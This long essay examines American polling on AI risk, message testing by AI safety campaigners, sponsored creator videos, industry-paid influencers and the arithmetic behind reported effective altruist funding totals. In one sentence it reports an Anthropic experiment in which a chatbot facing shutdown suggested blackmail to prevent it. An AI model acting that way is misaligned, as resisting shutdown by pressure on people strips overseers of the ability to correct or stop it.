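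The figures on extinction and catastrophe are the easiest to misuse. AIPI's first poll found that 86 per cent of voters believed AI "could accidentally cause a catastrophic event", and Data for Progress asked whether AI "could eventually" threaten humanity's survival. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a hundred can honestly say yes to both. The results show that most people don't rule out disaster, but not whether they expect it.

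For the *Carnegie California AI Survey*, Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Californians a list of risks and asked which concerned them most. Privacy came first, with 72 per cent, and 56 per cent picked loss of human control over AI. Carnegie had no stake in finding majority concern about control, so that concern isn't only a product of advocates' questions. But just 38 per cent picked help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. In its polls on SB 1047, AIPI had presented biological weapons as one of the two dangers in the supporters' argument, though judging by this later survey, most Californians would not have put them among their main worries. The other danger, cyber attacks, was closer to public concern, as 61 per cent were concerned about cybersecurity.

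Polls about how AI will affect people's votes deserve the most caution. Roughly three quarters of the Data for Progress respondents said they would be less likely to support a candidate who took money from AI companies' super PACs, political committees that may spend without limit, but few people like to admit that corporate money in politics doesn't bother them. The poll's comparison with other donors is more informative, because respondents could have objected equally to all of them. About 72 per cent were concerned about spending by AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, and 85 per cent about AI money. Yet HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) noted days before the election that voters still didn't rank AI high among the issues that would decide their votes.

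## Message testing, paid creators and sponsored videos

Campaigners who test messages write several versions of an argument, show them to samples of people, compare the reactions by party, age or sex, and then pay to spread whichever version did best. A small change of wording that alters the result is a problem for a pollster, but it helps a campaigner choose which wording to use. AI safety organisations have done all of this and published a good deal about how they did it.

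### The first tests

Weiss-Blatt attacked the practice in two 2023 articles called *The AI Panic Campaign*. According to Ben's Bites' summary, *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy*, she accused the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory of looking for the stories that best convince people AI will wipe them out, and of tailoring the wording to each audience. For example, "dangerous AI" worked better on Republicans and "superintelligent AI" on Democrats. She thought the aim was to win support for a moratorium by creating a sense of imminent threat.

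The Campaign for AI Safety was open about its work. In *An update on the Campaign for AI Safety dot org*, Nik, one of its organisers, invited readers of the effective altruism forum to contribute narratives for testing, linked to survey results about billboards and mentioned a planned handbook on how to talk about extinction. He also reported that the campaign's account held $2,073.24 and that a trial radio advertisement was running on two stations in Cairns, Australia. A campaign this small can't have done much to frighten the American public.

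Using different words for different parties isn't dishonest in itself, but "dangerous AI" and "superintelligent AI" don't mean the same thing. Almost nobody wants dangerous AI. A Republican who agrees to stop it hasn't necessarily agreed to stop superintelligent AI, which he may think is safe.

The Existential Risk Observatory tested news items rather than slogans. In April 2023 it recruited 350 Americans through Prolific, a website that finds survey participants, and ran seven surveys of 50 people each. Participants named three things that might cause human extinction in the next century, estimated how likely AI was to do so, and rated their concern from 0 to 10. They then read or watched one item and answered again.

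Every item raised average concern, by between 0.7 and 1.5 points. After an Economist item, 52 per cent of participants showed more awareness of AI as a possible cause of extinction. The figure was 48 per cent for items from CNBC and CNN and for an article by Yudkowsky in Time, and about 30 per cent for two items from Fox News. Yudkowsky's article raised the average probability the most, by 11 percentage points.

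The Observatory concluded that outlets people trust are more persuasive, and more than 80 per cent of participants trusted the four best performers, compared with about 58 per cent for Fox. But with 50 people per item, the gap between 52 and 48 per cent is two people. The items also differed in length and in whom they quoted. A more serious weakness is that no group read something unrelated and then answered again. People who give a number, read an alarming article and immediately answer the same question again can guess which way their answer is expected to move.

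Before reading anything, 12.3 per cent of these participants had named AI as a possible cause of extinction, up from 6.9 per cent in a similar study in December 2022. The Observatory reports this as growth of 178 per cent, but the increase is 78 per cent.

### Jobs and children ahead of extinction

The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, ran the most detailed test with the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, and the campaign agency Blue State. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025.

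Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly, a problem with polls that ask whether an issue is important. A score of zero means that people picked a message as the most compelling about as often as the least compelling.

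Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. Messages about children drew a stronger response from women and people over 65. Trump voters and the oldest respondents were the most receptive to messages about weapons of mass destruction, and people aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to those about inequality. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups but ranked fourth of six among 18-to-24-year-olds, although the paper's summary says it did worst "across all demographics".

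This method ranks the six themes but doesn't measure how strongly each would motivate people. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so some theme must come last even if all six would get people to sign petitions, or if none would. Trippenbach and colleagues also mention that people in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme with the highest score may therefore not lead to much action, which is a problem for a study of mobilisation.

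They also asked whom to approach. In June 2025 Seismic had surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and its analysts sorted the respondents into 20 groups by their attitudes. The paper recommends two of these groups as particularly receptive. One is the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", who are well educated, use AI a lot, worry about it and go to more protests than their neighbours. Commercial marketers routinely sort people this way, but it is also what Weiss-Blatt means when she says that AI safety groups study how to aim their messages.

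Other tests suggest that concrete stories work better than abstract ones. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one of several stories about harm from AI. All the stories increased concern, but those about an individual victim increased it more than those with statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

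The computer scientist Andrew Ng writes in his letter *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that a British test also found that warnings of extinction largely failed, while messages about environmental damage and AI in warfare did better. Ng doesn't name the group, but his description fits Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements. On its Manifund page, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the Lab asked for $52,750 and proposed testing eight versions of a message on about 1,600 people, then advising at least two large advocacy organisations on their messages. One risk it listed was that messages that work in an experiment may not move anyone outside it.

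### Engagious and the order of arguments

In a dial test, people listening to a speech or watching a video turn a dial up when they like what they hear and down when they don't. Software averages the readings from moment to moment, so researchers can see which sentence a group such as conservative men disliked. The readings only record people's reactions at the time, so researchers can't tell from them what people will think the next day.

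The research firm Engagious used this method in July and August 2026 on separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends telling the story in a fixed order. The speaker starts with problems people already have, such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy, and then describes the Hugging Face break-in. After that, the speaker mentions catastrophes, including AI itself threatening humanity, and ends with what the government should do.

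The order came out of a failure in the July groups, where the script had cited Musk, Altman and Amodei's worries about catastrophe as a reason for people to worry too. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but it didn't persuade conservatives. For August, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the break-in. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and the company reports "a sizable persuasive effect". It gives no scores, number of participants or client, so readers can't check the claim. Engagious had also changed the script to acknowledge that the danger sounded like science fiction, and had replaced an argument that AI makes people "dumber" with one that it is dehumanising.

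The July participants supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds for voters in general, campaigners may not need to frighten people about extinction to win support for these rules.

Engagious also tested an optimistic script for the other side and found many weak arguments in it. For instance, participants did not believe the promises of miraculous progress in health and food production. This result is a poor guide to how the industry would do in a real campaign, because the industry would test its own script and drop the weak arguments.

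### Why the tests don't show lasting change

None of these researchers report questioning the same people again weeks later. The Observatory admits that it measured only short-term effects. Seismic's respondents chose between messages in a single sitting, and the Engagious participants reacted to a script in a focus group. To show lasting change, a researcher would have to show the message to a random half of a sample and something else to the other half, then ask both halves the same questions a month or more later. Even then, it would be better to count how many people signed a petition than how many said they would.

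A message that does well in an experiment where nobody answers it may do much worse in a campaign, where people also hear replies. In Colson and Ball's poll on SB 1047, the supporters' lead shrank as respondents read more arguments and endorsements.

University researchers who were not running a campaign have found modest effects. In a University of Zurich experiment, texts about existential threats raised participants' fear of such threats, but participants remained much more concerned about present problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs. This fits Seismic's results, since people can become more afraid of extinction without ranking it as their top concern.

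The evidence on jobs is less encouraging for campaigners. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts that transformative AI would arrive at dates from 2026 to 2060. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that people who saw the earlier dates were slightly more worried, but their views on government safety nets didn't change significantly. Menon and Zhang varied the date, not the argument, so they didn't test Seismic's messages. But their study is a reason not to assume that the winning theme in a forced choice changes what people want from government.

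### Paying creators

AI safety organisations mostly have small audiences of their own. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got only about 8,000 views on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. A video it paid another creator to make with it got 1.6 million, and an episode of Hank Green's SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million. These figures come from *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a Washington Post story republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The article doesn't include the fees for either video. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, told the reporters that there was a "massive awareness gap with the public" and that people now get much of their information from creators.

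Other organisations train or fund creators directly. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley took on about a dozen, including former climate activists and someone who had made TikTok videos about books. For eight weeks, 60 per cent of their posts had to be about AI's impact on society. The rule did not require a particular conclusion, and a video about automation at work counted as much as one about catastrophe. One fellow, Janet Oganah, whose audience is about 70 per cent women, posts mainly about jobs.

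The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a media programme it launched in 2025, and its application form says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. Weiss-Blatt reported in Techdirt that Open Philanthropy had granted $7,533,224 to Kurzgesagt and $4,265,355 to Rational Animations, both of which make animated explainers. At $100,000 a month, the Future of Life Institute would need almost ten years to spend their combined total.

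Weiss-Blatt says that both channels are "tailored for kids", but gives no figures for their audiences or for how many of their videos are about AI. She also quotes Rational Animations as saying that it and Open Philanthropy agreed, in their talks, that an educational video works better if viewers can easily fall into an "intellectual rabbit hole" afterwards. In her article this sounds like recruitment to a cult, but it could equally describe offering viewers further reading.

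Whether viewers knew who was paying matters more. YouTube's *Watching videos with branded content, sponsorships & endorsements* distinguishes endorsements, in which the creator's own opinion is part of an advertiser's message, from sponsorships, in which someone else has financed all or part of the video. YouTube also says that branded content in videos directed to children carries a disclosure that children can understand. So if Weiss-Blatt is right about the audience, any sponsored video on these channels needs a particularly clear notice. A general grant to a channel is harder to classify, because the donor did not pay for a particular video.

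Green's case shows why YouTube's distinction is useful. He called the idea that AI would kill us "silly" and said he was a very optimistic person, but he had accepted money from ControlAI, which warns of that outcome. Any viewers who took the SciShow episode for his personal endorsement were mistaken, but it was accurate to see it as an episode ControlAI had sponsored on a subject he finds interesting. The Philadelphia Inquirer calls the video sponsored but doesn't describe what viewers saw on screen. Green also pointed to unsponsored interviews on his own channel with people on several sides of the question.

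Creators also test messages, though they don't call it that. Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel about AI safety has more than 300,000 subscribers, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot facing shutdown suggested that it could blackmail someone to prevent it. The video flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail elsewhere in Anthropic's research paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

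### Choosing an argument by its effect

Ng says he respects anyone who sincerely fears extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public for "whatever messages will turn people against AI". When he hears an argument against AI, he asks whether the people making it are consistent or just promoting whatever they think will sway the public at the time. He has his own interests, since he runs an AI education company and supports the White House's plan to override state laws on AI development.

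His complaint has some force against Seismic, because somebody who joins a campaign to protect children might reasonably want to know that its organisers are mainly worried about the end of the world. In a footnote, Trippenbach and colleagues write that they and other members of the AI safety community "were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". But they advise against opening with that danger in public, because most people don't respond to it.

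This criticism has much less force against people who keep talking about extinction even though the message tests badly. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded Palisade Research, told the creators in Berkeley that he introduces himself to strangers in bars and airports and tells them, "I think we might all die." ControlAI has sponsored a video called "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". This hardly hides the real concern, though critics may call it alarmist.

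In 2023 Weiss-Blatt objected to campaigners who emphasised the risk of extinction, and in 2026 she wrote that they were changing their message after failing for years to interest the public in it, according to the opening lines in Reletter's *AI PANIC*. The two criticisms are consistent, because she thinks the alarm is unfounded whatever form it takes. But that means she objects mainly to what campaigners believe, and only secondarily to message testing.

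Advocates reply that every serious campaign tests its messages. *Messages, frames and messengers*, by someone who has worked on climate change for more than ten years, describes how Climate Outreach, a British organisation, turns audience research into free guidance and trains people to use it. The writer wants the same for AI safety. A technology founder new to the field argues in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* that safety rules won't survive the industry's lobbying without an organised public, and that concrete, nearby harms are what move people to organise. These arguments show that testing is normal and perhaps necessary, but not that it is honest, since commercial advertisers test messages too.

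The better reply is that the public lacks information. In a small pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52 per cent of people became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after spending three minutes on an article explaining superintelligence, and 56 per cent became more supportive of federal regulation. The Engagious participants who had never heard of the Hugging Face break-in changed their minds when they learned about it, and the break-in was real. But Wilson's readers saw only one article, and a rise in concern doesn't show whether an article informed people or swayed them by presenting only one side.

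### Where clear presentation becomes deception

Ng's test depends on sincerity, which outsiders can't check. Asking what the audience doesn't know is more practical. A campaigner deceives people by leading them to believe something the campaigner thinks is false, or by holding back a fact that would probably change their response. The second kind of deception concerns facts the audience can't be expected to find out alone, particularly who is paying, how typical the example is and what the proposed law would do. It doesn't require every advertisement to list the arguments against it.

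By this standard, campaigners may choose a more persuasive argument over a more important one if both support the same request. A doctor may tell a teenager who won't listen to warnings about cancer that smoking is expensive and makes his breath smell. If the teenager quits, he will save money and his breath will improve. For an AI campaign, the equivalent question is whether the law its organisers want would do anything about the harm they mention first.

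The Engagious script does only moderately well here. It mentions catastrophe openly, so it doesn't hide what the speaker fears. But it begins with jobs, data centres, children, dehumanisation and privacy, then asks for government safety tests, incident reports, a kill switch, stricter export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass their own AI safety laws and more local control over data centres. Only the last of these clearly addresses one of the opening concerns, though state laws might also protect children. None of the measures would save anyone's job. Engagious writes that the idea was to tap into people's present worries and then "harness that credibility". A listener who supported the package to keep her job would have misunderstood it, and the script would have encouraged that misunderstanding.

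The Seismic paper has a clearer fault. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss Adam Raine, a teenager who took his own life after conversations with a chatbot, and explain that such cases lead people to think these deaths are more common than they may be. They then recommend such stories for getting AI on to the political agenda, "regardless of how common they may be". Raine's death is a legitimate subject for a campaign about chatbots and children. But a campaigner who uses it because it makes people overestimate the danger, and leaves out how rare such deaths are, is deceiving people, even though the story is true. Spartz's new title is fair if the video quickly makes clear that the "murder" took place in an experiment, but it too misleads anyone who reads only the title.

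Viewers can judge a paid video properly if a notice names the sponsor and the creator makes only claims that he or she would defend. The Frame fellows chose their own conclusions, but their followers would probably still want to know why a channel about books had suddenly turned to AI, which a single sentence could explain.

The industry's supporters also pay creators. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* relays an investigation by the magazine WIRED into Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to a political fundraising group backed by major figures in American technology. *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article on the same investigation, says that in April 2026 a marketing agency offered lifestyle influencers $5,000 a video. The agency wanted creators with "left-of-center" audiences, particularly women who post about family life. It supplied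 sample scripts about China stealing American jobs, and viewers were not to learn who had paid for the videos.

If this account is right, the agency did something worse than anything the AI safety groups described here are known to have done. It supplied the opinion as well as the subject, and viewers would have thought the opinion was the creator's own. Judging by the Data for Progress poll on AI money in the midterms, they would probably have cared about the source.

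The scriptwriters had reason to expect the message about China to persuade people. In a poll by America's New Majority Project, support for rapid AI development rose after people read about China. In a section on how to use the data, the group advised that the threat "can soften support for restrictions", while noting that rapid development remained a minority position. There is no evidence that Build American AI used this poll, but people on the industry's side clearly test messages for their effect too.

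They also lead with subjects other than AI. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs whose backers include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Before the Texas primary in March 2026, one of its affiliates, American Mission, spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress (The Texas Tribune, 2026). The advertisement called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned investment in technology to "defeat China", but it made no explicit reference to AI. Seismic advised talking about AI through subjects that people already care about, whereas voters could have watched this advertisement without realising it had anything to do with AI.

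## Did advocacy make the public afraid of AI?

David Sacks claims that AI safety organisations have succeeded in changing people's minds about AI on a national scale. According to Roytburg, he cited a poll in which 83 per cent of respondents in China thought the benefits of AI outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. Sacks attributed the difference to "propaganda money", which he said had paid for a global campaign about "Godlike" AI.

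### The survey behind the comparison

The polling company Ipsos (2024) surveyed 23,685 adults in 32 countries, most of them online, between 19 April and 3 May 2024. It asked whether they agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". Americans were almost evenly divided, with 39 per cent agreeing and 41 per cent disagreeing.

The question was about products and services. Somebody may hate chatbots without ever having thought about extinction, or like a translation app and still be afraid of superintelligence, so a low score is a poor measure of the fear that Sacks accuses the donors of spreading.

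The samples also differed. Ipsos's American sample represents adults under 75, but Ipsos warns that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated or affluent than the country as a whole and reflects the views of the "connected" part of the population. The 44-point gap is far too large to be chance, since Ipsos puts the margin of error for a sample of 1,000 at 3.5 points. But the survey can't show how much of the gap comes from leaving out poorer and rural Chinese people, who might be less enthusiastic.

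The same Ipsos survey asked whether respondents trusted *people* not to discriminate against any group, and 60 per cent agreed in China but only 35 per cent in the United States. This gap has nothing to do with AI, so Chinese respondents are either more trusting in general or readier to agree with positive statements in surveys. They didn't agree with everything, as only 34 per cent said AI products made them nervous, compared with 64 per cent of Americans. They were also more optimistic about AI's economic effects, with 72 per cent expecting it to improve their country's economy, compared with 24 per cent of Americans.

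The comparison shows that well-connected Chinese people are much happier with AI products than Americans are. It can't show why, because the two countries differ in politics, press, economic growth and trust in institutions, as well as in what donors have funded.

### Where people distrust AI

If Sacks is right, distrust should be greatest where campaigns run, should have grown with the spending, and should concern the dangers campaigners talk about.

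Other countries in the Ipsos survey were just as sceptical as the United States. The share who saw more benefits than drawbacks was 36 per cent in the Netherlands, 38 in Belgium, 40 in Canada and 41 in France. Britain, where ControlAI is based and effective altruism took shape, was more positive than any of them, at 46 per cent. None of these surveys measured campaign spending, so they can't be used to test its effect exactly, but it is unlikely that American donors caused the scepticism in Belgium.

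Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries and uses a different question. About half of adults in the United States were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, as were about half in Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. In South Korea the figure was 16 per cent. Sacks seems to accept that the pattern extends beyond the United States. Fortune (2026) reports that he said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that optimism about AI was generally "a lot lower" in Western countries.

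In the Ipsos data, the six countries where people were most likely to say AI made them nervous were Ireland, New Zealand, Britain, the United States, Australia and Canada. Sacks didn't mention this, but it is the best evidence for his view in the data. Most of the campaigners' articles and videos are in English, so this is the pattern one would expect if their warnings had spread through English-language media. But English-speaking countries also share newspapers and films. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that a notable share of Americans mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey* when describing AI's risks in their own words. She couldn't remember any film that had portrayed smartphones as sinister. Hollywood films had been frightening people about AI for decades before Open Philanthropy made its first grant.

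Opinion within the United States doesn't closely match where the campaigns were fought either. California had the biggest fight over an AI safety bill, but a survey in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that in all 50 states more people feared too little regulation of AI than too much. This is weak evidence, since online campaigns reach every state.

### Whether distrust grew with the spending

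On the measure Sacks chose, American opinion of AI hardly moved as the donors spent more. The share who saw more benefits than drawbacks was 35 per cent in 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), and 37 per cent in the summer of 2023, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024). In 2024 it was 39 per cent, the highest of the three and the figure Sacks cited as a sign of the damage. The four-point rise could be chance. Over the last part of that period, Weiss-Blatt's estimate of the donors' total spending tripled, though some of that increase may come from fuller counting.

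Pew's question on concern and excitement gives him more support. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, according to Stanford HAI. Both open letters came out in 2023, but that was also the first full year in which anybody could use ChatGPT. Across the countries Ipsos surveyed, the average share of people who said AI products made them nervous also rose, by 13 points to 52 per cent between its 2022 and 2023 surveys. Ipsos changed some of the countries between surveys and its question differs from Pew's, but a similar rise in so many places suggests a common cause, and ChatGPT is the obvious candidate.

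Pew's figure then stopped rising and was still about half in the spring of 2025, after two more years of grants. Fox News, which asked about worry, did find a rise of seven points between late 2023 and late 2025, so distrust may have deepened among people who already had doubts. Neither series has the steady rise one would expect if more spending produced more fear, although a campaign could have its whole effect at the start and then only maintain it.

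A change along party lines is harder to attribute to the donors. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026, in which 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 per cent in 2024. Among Democrats and people who lean towards them, this distrust rose by 20 points to 74 per cent, while among Republicans it fell from 70 to 61 per cent. Between the two surveys, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Some of the distrust of AI that polls record is therefore probably distrust of whoever is in charge of it. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, only 31 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest figure of any country, compared with an average of 54 per cent.

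### What people are afraid of

The polls largely support Matthew Adelstein's reply to Sacks that most people's fears about AI differ from the donors'. In Pew's February survey, about seven in ten adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure, while 3 per cent expected AI to make it more secure. In a 2024 Pew survey, 64 per cent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years and 5 per cent expected more.

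When Pew asked people to name the main risks in their own words, many wrote about losing human abilities and relationships. One teacher feared that children would stop developing curiosity and the ability to solve problems. Few AI safety organisations campaigned on such concerns before 2025. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 Seismic Foundation poll. Transformer and Seismic both have ties to AI safety, so neither had a reason to want that result.

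Adelstein's point has two limits. First, loss of control was also among the main fears people described to Pew, and it is near the centre of what AI safety organisations warn about. People may mean something milder by it, since Yam links it to their feeling that they can't tell when they are dealing with AI and can't opt out. Second, since 2025 some campaigners have opened with jobs and children because those messages tested well. If the public's fears now match the campaigns more closely, that may be because campaigners copied the public.

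For years the AI safety movement made little attempt to reach the public. Transformer describes a field that preferred long blog posts and private meetings with policymakers, partly because its members feared that attention would set off a race to build superintelligence. A protest the movement held in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Around the same time, an NBC News poll found that AI had a worse net rating among voters than the immigration agency ICE. Many Americans evidently dislike AI without having joined the movement, or perhaps even noticed it.

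### The jump in September 2026

The salience of AI moved much faster than opinion about it. In September 2026 the Democratic pollster David Shor, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reported that the salience of AI had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. After that rise, he said, AI ranked 22nd out of 39 issues voters care about, about level with crime.

Shor's remark doesn't include the size of the previous year's rise, so a doubled increase could still be small. Mowshowitz, who has long warned about AI and would presumably welcome a large shift, writes that salience "for now remains low". In the same polling, 64 per cent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI *could* threaten humanity's survival, but this is another "could" question, so it doesn't show how many expect AI to do so.

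The Hugging Face break-in alone seems to have made rather little impression on the public, so it probably doesn't explain the jump by itself. It had been public since July, but most people in Engagious's August groups still hadn't heard of it. In Shor's comparison, salience rose at least as much in a single week in September as in the whole previous year, which included the weeks after the break-in became public. Jacob Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei's essay, the other chief executives' endorsements and hearings in Congress then brought publicity.

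This supports part of Sacks's argument. Publicity matters, and some of it was organised: Coxon's newspaper interview was ready before he posted. But donors did not control most of it. Amodei and Sam Altman run AI companies, the senators had their own reasons for holding hearings, and the president drew still more attention to the warnings by calling them a hoax. The publicity was also about a real break-in, and helping people learn of an event sooner is different from inventing a danger.

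Personal experience of AI changed too slowly to explain a jump in one week, but it better explains the slow growth of distrust. About half of American adults now use chatbots, and the share who have heard a lot about AI has risen from 26 per cent in 2022 to about half. Adults under 30 use AI the most, yet Gottfried and colleagues found them more likely than older people to expect it to harm both society and themselves. Their pessimism may not come from using AI, because they also face the longest careers alongside it and probably see more online videos about it, including sponsored ones.

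Evidence from abroad also weakens the explanation that experience of AI turns people against it. In a 2025 survey of workers in 47 countries, more than 80 per cent of those in India, China and Nigeria used AI regularly at work, and they trusted it more than North Americans and Europeans, who used it less. The survey was online, and its Nigerian respondents were unusually urban and educated. Even in the United States, Ipsos's summary page *Artificial Intelligence* describes the feelings of people who use AI at work as mixed but leaning slightly positive. The same page reports that Republicans are friendlier to data centres than Democrats but are still more likely to oppose building them than to support it. Experience of AI probably turns people against it more often when it threatens their job or leads to construction near their home than when it saves them time at work.

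### An hour of persuasion at Harvard

These trends can't isolate the effect of an argument on the people who hear it. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, tried to measure that effect at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

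Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times. Their median answer moved from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, which means only that the middle respondent crossed the boundary between them. The mean rose by about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. A third of the 89 raised their estimate, 7 per cent lowered it and 61 per cent didn't change it.

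The effect depended heavily on how much people already knew.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject. Twenty per cent of the experts is two people, so their apparent move towards scepticism could easily be chance.

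The figure for newcomers may not show that campaigns have a great deal of room to persuade the public, even though most people also know little about the arguments. These newcomers had chosen to attend a talk with "everyone dies" in the title. On average, their initial estimates were about as high as those of people who knew the arguments well, so something other than the arguments had already worried them, or had at least led the worried ones to attend.

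Like the Existential Risk Observatory's tests, the study had no comparison group and no later follow-up, and people could tell which answer the speaker hoped for, though the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if none of them changed their minds, the share who raised their estimate falls from 33 to 22 per cent. Soares had an obvious interest in the result because he was both the speaker and a co-author. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selected audience and the social pressure, and say the result may not apply to other speakers or audiences.

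### How large the effect could be

Even if all the changes at Harvard were real and lasting, they would not easily explain a change in national opinion. Pew's measure of concern rose by 14 points in 2023. The United States has roughly 260 million adults, so about 36 million more people became concerned. A campaign that won over a third of the people it reached would have had to reach about 110 million adults to produce that rise, and a third is a generous assumption for people who haven't chosen to attend a talk. ControlAI's sponsored SciShow episode got 1.8 million views, and it came out long after 2023.

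Only the news media had that kind of reach in 2023. A version of Sacks's claim that is harder to dismiss is that donors paid modest sums to the organisations behind two open letters, and journalists then spread the warnings without being paid. But the letters were news largely because famous scientists and the heads of AI companies had signed them. Donors helped to gather those people's opinions in one place, but did not have to invent them.

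The evidence is therefore consistent with advocacy having a moderate effect on some beliefs. Advocates have probably made more people aware of the argument that AI could cause extinction, and they may have helped make the surge of attention in September 2026 happen sooner. They are unlikely to be the main cause of Americans' general distrust of AI, because distrust is about as strong in several countries with less campaigning. Americans' distrust also mostly concerns dangers other than extinction, and it rose most sharply when ChatGPT was released.

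A randomised trial could measure how much campaigns now affect public fear of AI. An organisation planning to advertise would let independent researchers choose at random which cities or regions receive its campaign. The researchers would interview the same people in all the regions before the campaign began, a month after it ended and again after six months, without mentioning the campaign. News, films and AI products would reach both sets of regions, so any difference beyond chance would be the campaign's effect. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points, researchers need about 10,000 people in each group even with simple random samples, and usually more when they choose whole regions at random.

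Nobody can run an experiment on what happened in 2023, but Pew draws its American surveys from a standing panel, so some of the same people may have answered before and after the letters. Researchers could ask them whether they had heard of the letters at the time. If concern rose more among those who had, this wouldn't prove that the letters were responsible, because worried people follow AI news more closely and memories are unreliable. But if concern rose just as much among people who had never heard of the letters, it would be very hard to argue that the letters' backers had bought the change in opinion.

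## How the totals of effective altruist funding are calculated

Critics argue more often from what the campaigns cost than from what they achieve, which a trial might show. Four totals are in circulation, all of which appear in Nirit Weiss-Blatt's work: $500 million, $883 million, "over $1 billion" and $1.6 billion. People who repeat these totals seldom explain what they include. The totals differ mostly because Weiss-Blatt changed what she counted, not because donors suddenly gave more.

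### From $500 million to $1.6 billion

Weiss-Blatt published the $500 million figure in Techdirt in December 2023. She added up grants made since 2014, using funders' websites and two public lists of donations. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, and the rest from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the FTX Future Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and similar bodies. She left out grants for work on AI's present effects, such as unfair decisions, lost privacy and disinformation.

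She mentioned the $883 million figure in a post on X, which survives in an online collection of links called *Test Information Space*. She wrote that neither the $500 million nor the $883 million included a $665 million cryptocurrency gift to the Future of Life Institute. With the gift, she put the totals at about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, and described both as "over $1 Billion". In November 2025, Fortune repeated her rounded figure as the combined giving of Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried.

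According to an endnote in Techdirt, the $1.6 billion includes about $780 million from Open Philanthropy and $674 million for the Future of Life Institute, which leaves about $146 million for everybody else. Weiss-Blatt writes that her previous figure for Open Philanthropy was $735 million. Subtracting that from $883 million leaves $148 million, almost the same remainder, so the $883 million was very probably the same calculation without the institute.

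| Total | What it seems to count | Includes the cryptocurrency gift |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million (December 2023) | Grants for AI risk since 2014 | No |
| $883 million | The same funders, with more of Open Philanthropy's grant categories | No |
| Over $1 billion | Either of the above plus the gift | Yes |
| $1.6 billion (December 2024) | The $883 million, slightly updated, plus the institute | Yes |

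The total rose by $1.1 billion in a year, but $674 million of that came from adding an organisation that had received its big gift in 2021. Wider categories probably explain much of the rest. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, put Open Philanthropy's grants for the field at $330 million by 2023, less than half the $735 million in Weiss-Blatt's earlier count.

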